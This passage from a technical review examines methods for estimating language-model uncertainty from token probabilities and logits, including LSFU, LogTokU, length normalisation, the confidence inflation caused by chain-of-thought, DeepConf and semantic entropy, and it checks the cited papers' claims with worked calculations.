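Chen and colleagues propose a correction called log-scale focal uncertainty (LSFU). It multiplies the entropy by a factor that depends on how common the predicted label $y$ is:

$$\mathrm{LSFU} = \log_{10}\bigl(H\,(1 - P_{\text{prior}}(y))^2 + 10^{-8}\bigr)$$

$H$ is the entropy of the first token in bits, over the top 50 tokens, and $P_{\text{prior}}(y)$ is the share of examples in the dataset with label $y$. The small constant only prevents taking the logarithm of zero. If the entropy is 0.5 bits and the predicted label makes up 60% of the dataset, the factor is 0.16 and the score is −1.10. At the same entropy, if the predicted label makes up 5% of the dataset, the factor is 0.90 and the score is −0.35, which indicates more uncertainty.

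The correction therefore makes predictions of common labels look more certain. Chen and colleagues present it as a way to detect false confidence that comes from label priors, but if a model chooses a common label too readily, LSFU makes the error harder to spot. The correction by Holtzman and colleagues divides by the prior, so it has the opposite effect. LSFU would also leave the ranking of answers in the logic test unchanged, because each of the three labels made up a third of that dataset and the factor would be 0.44 for every answer.

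LSFU can still help as a base-rate adjustment if predictions of common labels are correct more often. Across the six datasets, it raised average AUROC from 0.710 to 0.749 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 0.731 to 0.747 for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, both 2024 models. The largest gain was on ACE, an event-classification dataset with many rare labels, where Llama's AUROC rose from 0.618 to 0.714.

The evidence on calibration is weaker. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, average ECE fell from 0.194 to 0.180, but about 90% of the improvement came from one dataset, CB, whose reported accuracies imply only 56 test questions. The ECE also depends on how one converts LSFU into a probability, since LSFU is a logarithm and usually negative.

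### LogTokU: logits as evidence

None of these scores shows whether a model spreads its probability because it has learned several correct answers or because it has learned none. Ma and colleagues, who gave the US presidents example, designed LogTokU (logits-induced token uncertainty) to separate the two cases. It computes an aleatoric score, for uncertainty about which of several candidates to choose, and an epistemic score, for uncertainty from a lack of knowledge.

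LogTokU treats logits as amounts of evidence, using a Dirichlet distribution. This is a probability distribution over possible sets of probabilities, with a positive parameter $\alpha_k$ for each candidate token. The expected probability of candidate $k$ is $\alpha_k/\alpha_0$, where $\alpha_0$ is the sum of the parameters. With two candidates and parameters of 3 and 3, the expected probabilities are 50% each, but a true split of 70 to 30 is quite plausible. With parameters of 3,000 and 3,000, the expected probabilities are still 50% each, but any split far from 50 to 50 is very unlikely.

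Ma and colleagues take the $K$ largest logits at a position and use them directly as the parameters $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_K$. The aleatoric score is the expected entropy under the Dirichlet distribution:

$$\mathrm{AU} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\alpha_k}{\alpha_0}\bigl(\psi(\alpha_k+1) - \psi(\alpha_0+1)\bigr)$$

Here $\psi$ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. The epistemic score falls as the total evidence grows:

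$$\mathrm{EU} = \frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\alpha_k+1)}$$

For example, logits of 20 and 18 give an epistemic score of 2/(21 + 19) = 0.050, and logits of 30 and 28 give 2/(31 + 29) = 0.033. The softmax probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12 in both cases, so any score computed only from these probabilities would be the same.

The aleatoric scores for the two pairs are 0.679 and 0.684, just below the maximum of 0.693 for two candidates, while the entropy of the softmax probabilities is only 0.37. LogTokU gives higher values because it divides the logits by their sum without exponentiating them, so logits of 20 and 18 become a split of 53% to 47%. The aleatoric score therefore does not measure how the model divides its probability between the candidates.

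Combining the two scores gives four cases. Ma and colleagues illustrate them with tokens from a medical answer by LLaMA-2-Chat.

| Aleatoric score | Epistemic score | Interpretation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The model does not know | "Chromium", recommended for diabetes |
| Low | High | The model knows little, but one candidate stands out | "Glucomannan", repeated from earlier in the answer |
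| Low | Low | The model is sure | "has been", a fixed phrase |
| High | Low | The model knows several suitable tokens | A comma |

LogTokU rates a token's reliability with a single number, $1/(\mathrm{AU}\cdot\mathrm{EU})$, so a low aleatoric score (AU) can offset a high epistemic score (EU). This fits poorly with the example that motivated the method, an answer about the future of the universe. Ma and colleagues classify that answer as a case where the model knows little but one candidate stands out, yet they count such cases as reliable when they score answers to questions.

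### Tests of LogTokU

Ma and colleagues tested LogTokU on Llama 2 and Llama 3 models from 2023 and 2024. One experiment used tweets that can express more than one emotion. The model always named the most likely emotion, and the researchers used an uncertainty score to decide whether it should also name the second most likely. A correct second label earned a point, and a wrong one could remove the point already earned. The epistemic score gave the best result with all six models, beating the best alternative by 1.6 to 11.4 points on a normalised scale.

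In the description of the competing scores, the rule based on maximum probability added a second label when that probability was high, and the rule based on entropy added one when entropy was high. High entropy usually goes with a low maximum probability, so the two rules would tend to add a second label in opposite cases. Either one of them was a poor competitor in this comparison or the description contains a mistake.

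The other experiment tested whether LogTokU could rank answers to TruthfulQA, the set of questions about common misconceptions. Ma and colleagues rated each answer by its least reliable tokens. They judged correctness with BLEURT, a learned measure of similarity to a reference text, and repeated the test with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the judge. The table gives the AUROC for entropy and LogTokU.

| Model | Entropy (BLEURT) | LogTokU (BLEURT) | Entropy (model judge) | LogTokU (model judge) |
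|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | 0.643 | 0.718 | 0.553 | 0.591 |
| Llama 2, 13B | 0.725 | 0.798 | 0.590 | 0.619 |
| Llama 2, 70B | 0.691 | 0.718 | 0.563 | 0.567 |
| Llama 3, 3B | 0.686 | 0.710 | 0.648 | 0.662 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 0.665 | 0.736 | 0.583 | 0.611 |
| Llama 3, 70B | 0.640 | 0.697 | 0.553 | 0.610 |

LogTokU outperformed entropy in all 12 comparisons, by an average of 5.5 points with BLEURT and about 3 points with the model judge. With the model judge, neither score was much better than guessing for most models. LogTokU's advantage also depended on rating each answer by its least reliable tokens. For the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the advantage was 7.3 points with the 25 least reliable tokens but 0.3 points with all tokens.

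These results show that LogTokU can rank answers somewhat better than entropy, but they don't establish that the level of the logits is the reason, because LogTokU's reliability score differs from entropy in both factors, including the aleatoric score, which compresses the differences between candidates.

### Does training fix the level of the logits?

LogTokU assumes that higher logits indicate more knowledge. But softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same constant to all of them doesn't change the cross-entropy loss. For example, logits of 4, 2 and 1 have the same loss as logits of 104, 102 and 101, but the epistemic score is 0.30 for the first set and 0.01 for the second. According to *Weak-Driven Learning* (2026), all the logits can therefore shift together during training without affecting the predictions.

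Ma and colleagues acknowledge this property but argue that training constrains the level anyway. They rewrite the loss for a correct token $k$ so that it resembles the loss used in evidential deep learning, a method that trains a classifier to output amounts of evidence. With $S = \sum_j (z_j + 1)$ and $E = \sum_j e^{z_j+1}$, their decomposition is

$$-\ln p_k = -\ln\frac{z_k+1}{S} \;-\; \bigl[(z_k+1) - \ln(z_k+1)\bigr] \;-\; \ln\frac{S}{E}$$

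The leading term is the evidential loss. Ma and colleagues interpret the other two terms as a penalty that limits the size of the logits, like the penalty in evidential deep learning.

However, the leading term contains $-\ln(z_k+1)$ and $+\ln S$, and the other two contain $+\ln(z_k+1)$ and $-\ln S$. These cancel, leaving $\ln E - (z_k + 1)$, which is ordinary cross-entropy. For the logits 20 and 18, with the first token correct, the evidential term is 0.644 and the supposed penalty is −0.517. For 30 and 28, they are 0.660 and −0.533. The total is 0.127 both times. As the logits rise, the supposed penalty falls by exactly as much as the evidential term increases. One could add and subtract any function of the logits in this way, so the decomposition does not show that the loss constrains their level.

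They also offer a proof that evidence accumulates during training. If a training step of size $\eta$ acts directly on the logits, it adds $\eta(1-p_k)$ to the logit of the correct token and subtracts $\eta p_i$ from every other logit. Over the whole vocabulary these changes add up to zero, so the average logit stays the same. Over the set $\mathcal{T}$ of top tokens that LogTokU uses, the total changes by

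$$\eta\Bigl(1 - \sum_{i \in \mathcal{T}} p_i\Bigr)$$

provided the correct token is in the set. This is never negative, which is the basis for the claim. But the increase equals $\eta$ times the probability outside the set, and the other tokens' logits fall by the same total. The step widens the gap between the top tokens and the rest, and that gap is already visible in the probabilities. If the correct token is not among the top tokens, their total falls.

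The proof also does not show that 3,000 examples leave more evidence than three. Suppose a question appears equally often with the answers a, b and c, and the model gives each a probability of one third. An example with answer a raises the logit of a by $\frac{2}{3}\eta$ and lowers the other two by $\frac{1}{3}\eta$ each. At this small step size, all three logits are back where they started after one example of each answer. Further examples change almost nothing, however many there are.

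In practice, training adjusts logits only through the network's weights, and other features of training can influence the logits' average level. The network computes each logit as the dot product of an output embedding $e_i$, a vector of weights for token $i$, and a hidden state $h$, a vector that represents the text so far. The average logit is therefore $\mu \cdot h$, where $\mu$ is the average output embedding. The initial weights set the starting value of $\mu$. Plain gradient descent would not change it, because the updates to the embeddings add up to zero. Common optimisers such as Adam rescale each weight's update separately, so the updates no longer cancel. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step, pulls $\mu$ towards zero. The average logit also varies with $h$, and familiar text may produce hidden states that raise it. The level would then carry some information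 about what the model knows, but as a side effect that may differ between models.

High logits may also be a sign of unstable training. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) describes how output logits can grow too large and make the loss jump or diverge. The developers of Google's PaLM model encountered this problem and introduced z-loss, an extra training loss term proportional to $(\ln Z)^2$, where $Z = \sum_j e^{z_j}$. Unlike cross-entropy, z-loss changes when the same constant is added to every logit. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) notes that it is minimized at $Z = 1$.

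Fixing the level of the logits in this way would not solve LogTokU's problem. When $Z = 1$, every logit equals the logarithm of its token's probability, so the logits add no information to the probabilities. None of the logits can be positive, so the evidence LogTokU counts would be zero. Z-loss is usually a weak penalty, so real models only come near this state. Energy-based scores have the same problem because they use $\ln Z$. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) recommends them for classifiers because softmax outputs cannot show where a model lacks knowledge. That may well be true, but the level of the logits may not show it either.

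Centring the output embeddings, the alternative to z-loss, subtracts their mean $\mu$ from each of them after every training step, so the average logit is always zero. Doing the same to a finished model would change LogTokU's scores, even though the model's probabilities and generated text would stay the same apart from rounding.

This suggests testing LogTokU by subtracting the average from the Llama models' logits and computing the score again. *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly* (2026), a paper on unstable reasoning, subtracts the average before comparing logits, because adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the softmax probabilities. If LogTokU still ranked answers better than entropy, its advantage would come from the gaps between the top tokens and the rest of the vocabulary. If the advantage disappeared, the level of the logits would matter in those models after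 all.

Ma and colleagues exclude from their method distilled models, which learn to reproduce a larger model's output probabilities, because the logits of such models no longer reflect the strength of the evidence. But ordinary pretraining also constrains only the probabilities, so their reason applies to pretrained models too. *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation* (2026) nevertheless applies the method to a distilled model. It trains a proxy to imitate a model whose logits are not public, then treats the proxy's logits as evidence. If this works, the success would be hard to attribute to evidence that the original model accumulated in training, because the proxy learned only from that model's outputs.

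## Uncertainty scores for a whole answer, with and without written reasoning

Scoring an answer of more than one token requires a rule for combining the token probabilities. The common rules differ widely in how much one low-probability token affects the score, and some depend heavily on the answer's length. Written reasoning also makes scoring harder, because the tokens of the final answer then tend to have probabilities near 1 whether the answer is right or wrong.

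### Combining the token probabilities

Let $p_t$ be the probability of the $t$-th token in an answer of $n$ tokens. The table gives the formulas of four common scores and their values for three invented answers.

| Score | Formula | 19 tokens at 0.99, one at 0.30 | 200 tokens at 0.99 | 20 tokens at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint probability | $\prod_t p_t$ | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Geometric mean | $\left(\prod_t p_t\right)^{1/n}$ | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
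| Arithmetic mean | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_t p_t$ | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Minimum | $\min_t p_t$ | 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

The geometric mean is the same as the length-normalised probability. Its inverse is the perplexity, which is 1.07 for the first answer.

Suppose the first answer is a sentence about a treaty, and the doubtful token is the year. If the model is calibrated on such tokens, the answer is correct about 30% of the time. The minimum token probability matches this rate, and the joint probability is a little too low. The two means are too high because they give the year no more weight than any other token.

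Now suppose the doubtful token is the verb, and the model could equally well have written "concluded" or "agreed" instead of "signed". The answer is then almost certainly correct, so the minimum and the joint probability overstate the uncertainty, and the means are more accurate.

A single very unlikely token can lower the geometric mean far more than the arithmetic mean, which it can lower by at most $1/n$. If the probability of the doubtful token were one in a million, the arithmetic mean would still be 0.94, but the geometric mean would drop to 0.50. The geometric mean is never higher than the arithmetic mean, and the two are equal only when all tokens have the same probability.

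None of the four scores can reveal a confident error. If a model gives every token of a wrong answer a probability of 0.99, both means and the minimum are 0.99, and the joint probability is low only if the answer is long.

### Length bias

The 200-token answer has a joint probability of 0.13, about half that of the answer with the doubtful year, although none of its tokens is doubtful. If the remaining 1% at each token belongs to other ways of saying the same thing, 0.13 is too low as a probability of being correct, and the answer may be almost certainly correct. If each token carried a separate 1% risk of a factual error, 0.13 would be the right probability that the whole answer is free of errors.

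Dividing by length removes this bias, but *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025) warns that it can introduce a new one. If the doubtful year is one token in a five-token answer and the other four tokens each have probability 0.99, the geometric mean is 0.78. It rises to 0.93 with 20 tokens and 0.98 with 100. A model that repeats the question before answering therefore looks more certain than one that answers in a phrase.

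*LBR* (2026), a paper on language models that recommend items, criticises length normalisation for treating all tokens as equally informative. Developers often restrict such models to the titles in a catalogue. Once a model has written enough to identify a title, the remaining tokens, which some researchers call "ghost tokens", have probabilities close to 1. They raise the geometric mean of the token probabilities in long titles.

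Length normalisation also doesn't remove a preference for one label. In the logic test by Yan and colleagues, Qwen3.5-9B nearly always preferred "unknown", and averaging each candidate string's token log-probabilities instead of summing them made no difference. Scoring only the first token of each label, instead of the whole string and its closing tag, raised accuracy from 33.3% to 56.8%.

The minimum also has a length bias. If each token has a 2% chance of falling below 0.30 for a harmless reason, the chance that an answer contains at least one such token is 33% for 20 tokens and 98% for 200 tokens.

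### Weighting tokens by relevance

A score can instead weight each token by how much it matters to the meaning of the answer:

$$S = \exp\Bigl(\sum_{t=1}^{n} w_t \ln p_t\Bigr), \qquad \sum_{t=1}^{n} w_t = 1$$

Equal weights give the geometric mean. In the treaty example, suppose the year gets half the weight and the other 19 tokens share the rest. The score is then 0.54 if the year is the doubtful token and 0.96 if the verb is. The geometric mean is 0.93 in both cases.

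*Shifting Attention to Relevance* (2023) applies this idea to entropy, multiplying each token's entropy by its share of the total relevance. *MARS* (2024) replaces length normalisation with weights from a separate model that rates how important each token is. It reports consistent improvements on three general question sets and one medical set. All the questions are in English and have objective answers, so the results may not extend to essays or open discussion.

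The weights come from another model's judgement, which can be wrong. They also can't make the score reflect uncertainty that is missing from the token probabilities. If the model gives the wrong year a probability of 0.99, the score is 0.99 whatever the weights are.

### Why the answer looks certain after reasoning

When a model reasons before it answers, the probability of an answer $a$ to a question $x$ is an average over all the reasoning texts $r$ that the model might write:

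$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\,p(a \mid x, r)$$

The answer tokens of a single reply give only $p(a \mid x, r)$, where $r$ is the reasoning written in that reply. Suppose 60% of a model's derivations lead to 12 and the other 40% lead to 15, and after either derivation the model writes the matching answer with a probability of 0.99. Averaged over derivations, 12 has a probability of about 0.60, but the score from a single reply is typically 0.99. If 12 is correct, about 40% of the replies are wrong, and their answer tokens typically score as high as those of the correct replies.

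When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, its uncertainty appears in which derivation it writes and no longer in the probabilities of the answer tokens. This happens even if the model is calibrated over its final answers, though Nakkiran and colleagues doubt that models using chain-of-thought are.

Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, tested the effect of written reasoning by giving seven models the more than 15,000 questions in MMLU twice. One prompt asked for the letter alone, and the other asked for at least three steps of reasoning before the letter. Five of the models were open, with 7 to 11 billion parameters, and the other two were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. All seven are now at least two years old.

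Reasoning raised the average probability of the chosen letter in all seven models, and the increase was larger for wrong answers than for correct ones. It also raised the expected calibration error (ECE) of the five open models, for example from 0.11 to 0.28 for Llama-3.1-8B. ECE fell from 0.13 to 0.11 for GPT-4o and from 0.21 to 0.18 for GPT-4o-mini.

Accuracy also changed, which makes these figures hard to interpret. Fu and colleagues therefore looked separately at the questions where a model chose the same letter under both prompts, so that its accuracy was the same. On these questions, ECE rose for all seven models, from 0.06 to 0.21 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.07 to 0.09 for GPT-4o.

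The larger rise for wrong answers is not very surprising, because correct answers generally started with higher probabilities and had less room to rise. If reasoning multiplied the odds of every chosen answer by five, a wrong answer with a probability of 0.60 would rise to 0.88, and a correct one with a probability of 0.95 would rise to 0.99. This would still harm the confidence score, because the gap between the correct and wrong answers would shrink from 0.35 to 0.11.

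One of their examples shows that reasoning can raise the probability of an answer it doesn't support. A model had to find which of four options is not a symptom of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. It wrote that all four were symptoms, then chose the correct option with a probability about 10 percentage points higher than without reasoning.

Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, tested the cause more directly in models that answer questions about images. They propose that reasoning commits the model to a conclusion before it writes the answer, an effect they call "implicit answer conditioning". They took 3,900 Qwen3-VL-8B replies whose reasoning mentioned the final answer, replaced every exact mention with a placeholder, and recomputed the probability of the same answer. The table gives the prediction-rejection ratio of the joint probability of the answer tokens.

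| Text before the answer | Prediction-rejection ratio |
|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0.498 |
| Reasoning | 0.141 |
| Reasoning, mentions of the answer removed | 0.475 |
| Reasoning, the same number of random tokens removed | 0.210 |

The last three rows are for the same answers, so differences in accuracy can't explain the recovery. This is good evidence that much of the lost ranking ability came from the model reading its own conclusion. The result was less clear on MathVista, a set of visual maths problems. Removing random tokens there made the ranking much worse, possibly because it removed steps needed for the calculation.

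These models were less confident when their reasoning was longer, so length alone doesn't explain the inflation. Models trained to reason had the same problem. On MathVista, the ratio was 0.432 for the instruction-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B without reasoning and 0.011 for its "Thinking" version, which was more accurate (80% against 64%). Perplexity and average token entropy did no better.

Text-only reasoning models can also lose most of their ranking ability. In *Identifying Influential N-grams in Confidence Calibration via Regression Analysis*, Ozaki, Hashimoto and colleagues (2026) tested nine open models on five multiple-choice datasets. They added the words "So, the answer is" after the reasoning and renormalised the probabilities of the option letters. All nine models were over-confident. For four of the six reasoning models, including GPT-oss and a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, AUROC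 was between 0.50 and 0.56, so the letter's probability was hardly better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

The results for the other three models, which were instruction-tuned, are harder to trust. Qwen2.5 answered only 27% of the questions correctly, compared with 20% to 25% for guessing, so the added phrase may not have suited it. In the distilled Qwen model, hesitant words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" were associated with higher confidence in the final letter, so the answer token may have a probability close to 1 even when the reply sounds unsure.

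### Answer tokens and full responses compared

If a model's uncertainty shows in its reasoning, a score that includes the reasoning tokens might capture it. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) tested this on maths word problems with five open models from 2024 and 2025, which have 3 to 8 billion parameters. The problems were 1,319 from GSM8K, 300 from the simpler SVAMP, and 400 from GSMHard, which resembles GSM8K but has larger numbers. The prompt contained one worked example and an instruction to put the final number after a fixed marker, so that a program could find it.

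For each response, they computed the arithmetic and geometric means of the token probabilities, once over the final number alone and once over everything the model wrote. They call the geometric mean "joint" probability. These scores need only the original response, unlike the self-checks, dropout and calibrators that the study also covers. The table gives the ECE of each score except the geometric mean over the final number, which was within 0.007 of the ECE for the arithmetic mean.

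| Model | Questions | Accuracy | ECE, final number | ECE, full response, arithmetic mean | ECE, full response, geometric mean | Accuracy plus arithmetic-mean ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 0.824 | 0.166 | 0.053 | 0.117 | 0.877 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSMHard | 0.350 | 0.622 | 0.457 | 0.320 | 0.807 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SVAMP | 0.827 | 0.169 | 0.057 | 0.170 | 0.884 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GSM8K | 0.775 | 0.218 | 0.124 | 0.092 | 0.899 |
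| Llama-3.2-3B | GSMHard | 0.258 | 0.725 | 0.636 | 0.597 | 0.894 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | SVAMP | 0.820 | 0.175 | 0.068 | 0.035 | 0.888 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | GSM8K | 0.650 | 0.304 | 0.253 | 0.219 | 0.903 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | GSMHard | 0.320 | 0.637 | 0.588 | 0.556 | 0.908 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | SVAMP | 0.728 | 0.244 | 0.164 | 0.127 | 0.892 |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking | GSM8K | 0.958 | 0.042 | 0.006 | 0.018 | 0.964 |
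| Qwen3-8B-Thinking | GSMHard | 0.810 | 0.190 | 0.144 | 0.128 | 0.954 |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking | SVAMP | 0.972 | 0.028 | 0.017 | 0.033 | 0.989 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | GSM8K | 0.938 | 0.062 | 0.035 | 0.028 | 0.973 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | GSMHard | 0.701 | 0.298 | 0.266 | 0.256 | 0.967 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | SVAMP | 0.943 | 0.057 | 0.032 | 0.025 | 0.975 |

Confidence in the final number was almost always close to 1. On GSMHard, Qwen3-8B-Thinking got 19.0% of the questions wrong, and its ECE, largest gap in any bin and Brier score were all 0.190. All three would equal the error rate if every answer had a confidence of exactly 1, so nearly all of the 76 wrong answers must have scored about 1. For both Qwen3 models, these three measures were within 0.001 of the error rate on all three datasets. For the other three models, the ECE was between 0.004 and 0.046 below the error rate.

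The low ECE of Qwen3-8B-Thinking on SVAMP, 0.028, therefore reflects only how few mistakes it makes there.

Ma and colleagues conclude that scores from the full response are better calibrated than scores from the final number in every combination of model and dataset. This is true of the arithmetic mean, but the geometric mean has one exception. For Qwen3-8B-Thinking on SVAMP, the ECE was 0.033 for the full response and 0.028 for the final number. Some of the confidence intervals also overlap.

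A score can have a lower expected calibration error (ECE) because it is lower for wrong responses, or only because it is lower for all responses. Written reasoning contains many places where the model could have chosen another word, and these lower the average token probability for right and wrong responses alike. If the model is over-confident, this improves calibration even if the score is no better at distinguishing right responses from wrong ones.

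The last column of the table helps separate the two explanations. Mean confidence differs from accuracy by at most the ECE, so it can't exceed accuracy plus ECE, and it equals that sum if no bin is under-confident. For Llama-3.1-8B, mean confidence on GSM8K must have been between 0.77 and 0.88. On GSMHard it was at most 0.81, and probably close to that, since few bins can be under-confident when accuracy is 35%. Mean confidence therefore seems to have hardly changed, even though accuracy was 47 points lower on GSMHard.

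This is an inference from published averages, which Ma and colleagues do not report as a result, but the other four models fit it. For each, the sum in the last column varies by at most 0.035 between datasets, while accuracy varies by 16 to 56 points. The score seems to have a typical level for each model, which happens to suit some datasets and not others.

Assigning a confidence of 0.8 to every response from Llama-3.1-8B would have given an ECE of 0.024 on GSM8K, 0.450 on GSMHard and 0.027 on SVAMP. All three are lower than the ECE of the full-response arithmetic mean. The comparison slightly favors the fixed confidence, because 0.8 was chosen with hindsight and a score spread over several bins picks up more random error. It still shows that these ECEs are not evidence that the score is informative.

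The Brier score gives better evidence. On GSM8K, the fixed confidence of 0.8 would have had a Brier score of 0.146, compared with 0.131 for the full-response arithmetic mean. On SVAMP the figures are 0.144 and 0.133. The mean must therefore contain some information about which responses are correct, though it reduces the squared error by only about a tenth. Ma and colleagues also plotted the running average of token probabilities for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K. The curves for correct and wrong responses overlapped at first, then separated as the reasoning went on, with the correct responses higher.

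A second claim has the same problem. The geometric mean had a lower ECE than the arithmetic mean on GSMHard for all five models, and Ma and colleagues take this as a sign that occasional low-probability steps are evidence of errors. But the geometric mean is always the lower of the two, so it should do better wherever the arithmetic mean is too high, even if those steps are not evidence of errors. It should also do worse where the arithmetic mean is already about right, as it did for Llama-3.1-8B on SVAMP. There it raised the ECE from 0.057 to 0.170, at least partly because some of the scores were now too low.

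Two details of the set-up also affect the comparison between models. Ma and colleagues used each model's recommended settings, so Llama-3.1-8B generated text at a temperature of 1 and the others at 0.6 or 0.7. Models choose improbable tokens more often at higher temperatures, which may be why Llama-3.1-8B had the lowest full-response scores. The DeepSeek model had learned to mark its final answer in a different format, which Ma and colleagues believe lowered its measured accuracy. If so, some of its apparent over-confidence comes from correct answers that the program failed to read.

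### Looking for weak points in the reasoning

An average over thousands of tokens can hide a single bad step, so several methods score only part of the reasoning. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) selects the reasoning tokens that matter to the answer using the model's attention weights, which indicate how much each earlier token contributes to the next prediction. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) keeps the 10% of tokens with the lowest probabilities, on the grounds that many high-probability tokens are generic. This filter made little difference to the paper's main result, a ranking of models by reasoning quality. The ranking had a correlation of 0.983 with one based on the mean log-probability of all tokens.

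*Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) starts from a measure that it calls token confidence, the negative average log-probability of the $k$ most likely tokens at a position:

$$C_t = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \ln p_t^{(j)}$$

With $k = 20$, this measure is 3.0 if each of the 20 tokens has a probability of 0.05. It is 7.2 if one token has a probability of 0.99 and the other 19 share the remaining 0.01 equally, because the logarithms of small probabilities are large negative numbers. The paper found that the average of this measure over a reasoning text separates correct texts from wrong ones, but warned that averaging can hide weak segments. Its method, DeepConf, therefore also averages the measure over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens and uses the lowest of these averages.

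Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, found that this lowest value mostly reflects how long the text is. A 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 attempted 200 problems from MATH500, a set of competition problems, and 300 from GSM8K, 16 times each. Mallappa compared correct and wrong solutions to the same problem, so differences in problem difficulty could not affect the results.

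| Score | AUROC, MATH500 | AUROC, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest window confidence | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Length, shorter is better | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| Lowest window confidence, effect of length removed | 0.486 | 0.520 |

Preferring the shorter solution worked at least as well as the confidence score. With the effect of length removed, neither the confidence score nor mean confidence was better than guessing.

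The minimum falls with length because confidence drifts slowly up and down over hundreds of tokens, so a longer text is more likely to contain a low stretch. Mallappa confirmed this within single solutions. As the scored part of a MATH500 solution grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens, its lowest window confidence fell by 0.74 on average. When Mallappa shuffled the tokens of the same solutions, which keeps the values but removes the drift, the minimum fell by only 0.15.

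The evidence comes from one small model, and only 31 of the MATH500 problems had both correct and wrong answers to compare. But *TokUR* (2025) supports the same conclusion, finding that length normalisation lowered the AUROC of the log-likelihood on three sets of maths problems, because wrong solutions tend to be longer and the unnormalised score penalises length. The length bias of the joint probability can thus be useful for written reasoning, although counting tokens alone may give much of the same benefit.

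Mallappa found a weak signal that length doesn't explain. In wrong solutions, a larger share of the variation in confidence came from rapid changes between neighbouring tokens than in correct ones. A score based on these changes had an AUROC of about 0.55 on both datasets after the effect of length was removed, but combining it with length gave no better ranking than length alone.

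## Scores from repeated samples or a second question

When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, the probabilities of its answer tokens don't reflect its uncertainty, but sampling several replies can reveal some of it. If 60% of a model's derivations lead to 12 and the rest lead to 15, ten replies to the same question will contain about six 12s and four 15s, even though each answer has a token probability near 1. Other methods involve asking the model whether an answer is correct, or disturbing the network and measuring how much the answer's probabilities change. All of these methods take more computation than reading the probabilities of a single reply.

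### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's sampled answers differ in meaning. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced it in 2023. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Farquhar and colleagues used it to detect false statements.

Suppose a user asks who wrote *Frankenstein*. The software samples ten answers at a temperature above zero. A smaller model, trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, compares the answers in pairs. Two answers go into the same group only if each implies the other. This test can be too strict. "Mary Shelley, in 1818" implies "Mary Shelley", but not the reverse, so the two may be put in separate groups even though both name the same author.

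The probability of each group is its share of the samples, and semantic entropy is the entropy of these shares. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark for detecting false statements, gives the formulas for $K$ samples in $M$ groups $C_1, \dots, C_M$:

$$p_k = \frac{|C_k|}{K}, \qquad H_{\text{sem}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{M} p_k \ln p_k$$

If seven answers name Mary Shelley, two name Percy Shelley and one names Lord Byron, the semantic entropy is 0.80 nats.

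With ten samples, every share is a multiple of 0.1. *OpenHalDet* (2026), another benchmark, makes finer distinctions by weighting each sample by its sequence likelihood and summing the weights in each group. A long wording then counts for less than a short one, unless the software corrects for length.

Grouping answers that mean the same thing corrects under-confidence caused by wording, such as when a probability of 0.70 was split among four names for the United States. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) tested the score on several models. The table shows the score's AUROC for three of the small models, released in 2024 and 2025, on trivia questions and two medical datasets. It also shows the AUROC of a single answer's sequence probability for comparison.

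| Model | Score | TriviaQA | BioASQ | MedicalQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Sequence probability | 0.664 | 0.656 | 0.690 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Semantic entropy | 0.884 | 0.737 | 0.688 |
| Qwen3 4B | Semantic entropy | 0.844 | 0.717 | 0.648 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Semantic entropy | 0.752 | 0.777 | 0.701 |

For the Llama model, semantic entropy was much better on trivia but no better on MedicalQA, where the model answered only 22% of the questions correctly. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from grouping answers by meaning, because semantic entropy also used several samples.

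Semantic entropy scores can rank answers well, but a score such as 0.80 nats needs a mapping fitted to labelled answers before anyone can read it as a probability of being wrong. In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026) describe such scores as scale-free. They fitted a mapping to a related entropy, then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 2024 model, to state the resulting probability in words, so it no longer needs repeated samples. On two sets of factual questions, the ECE of its stated uncertainty fell from 42.0% to 7.2%, and its AUROC rose from 0.52 to 0.82.

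### A version without the comparison of meanings

Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Probabilities Are All You Need*, a paper from the AAAI conference, estimate entropy from the sequence probabilities alone. Their score, PRO, requires no training and no second model. If $p_1 \ge \dots \ge p_K$ are the probabilities of the $K$ most likely answers, it is

$$\mathrm{PRO} = -\ln p_K - \sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{p_K}$$

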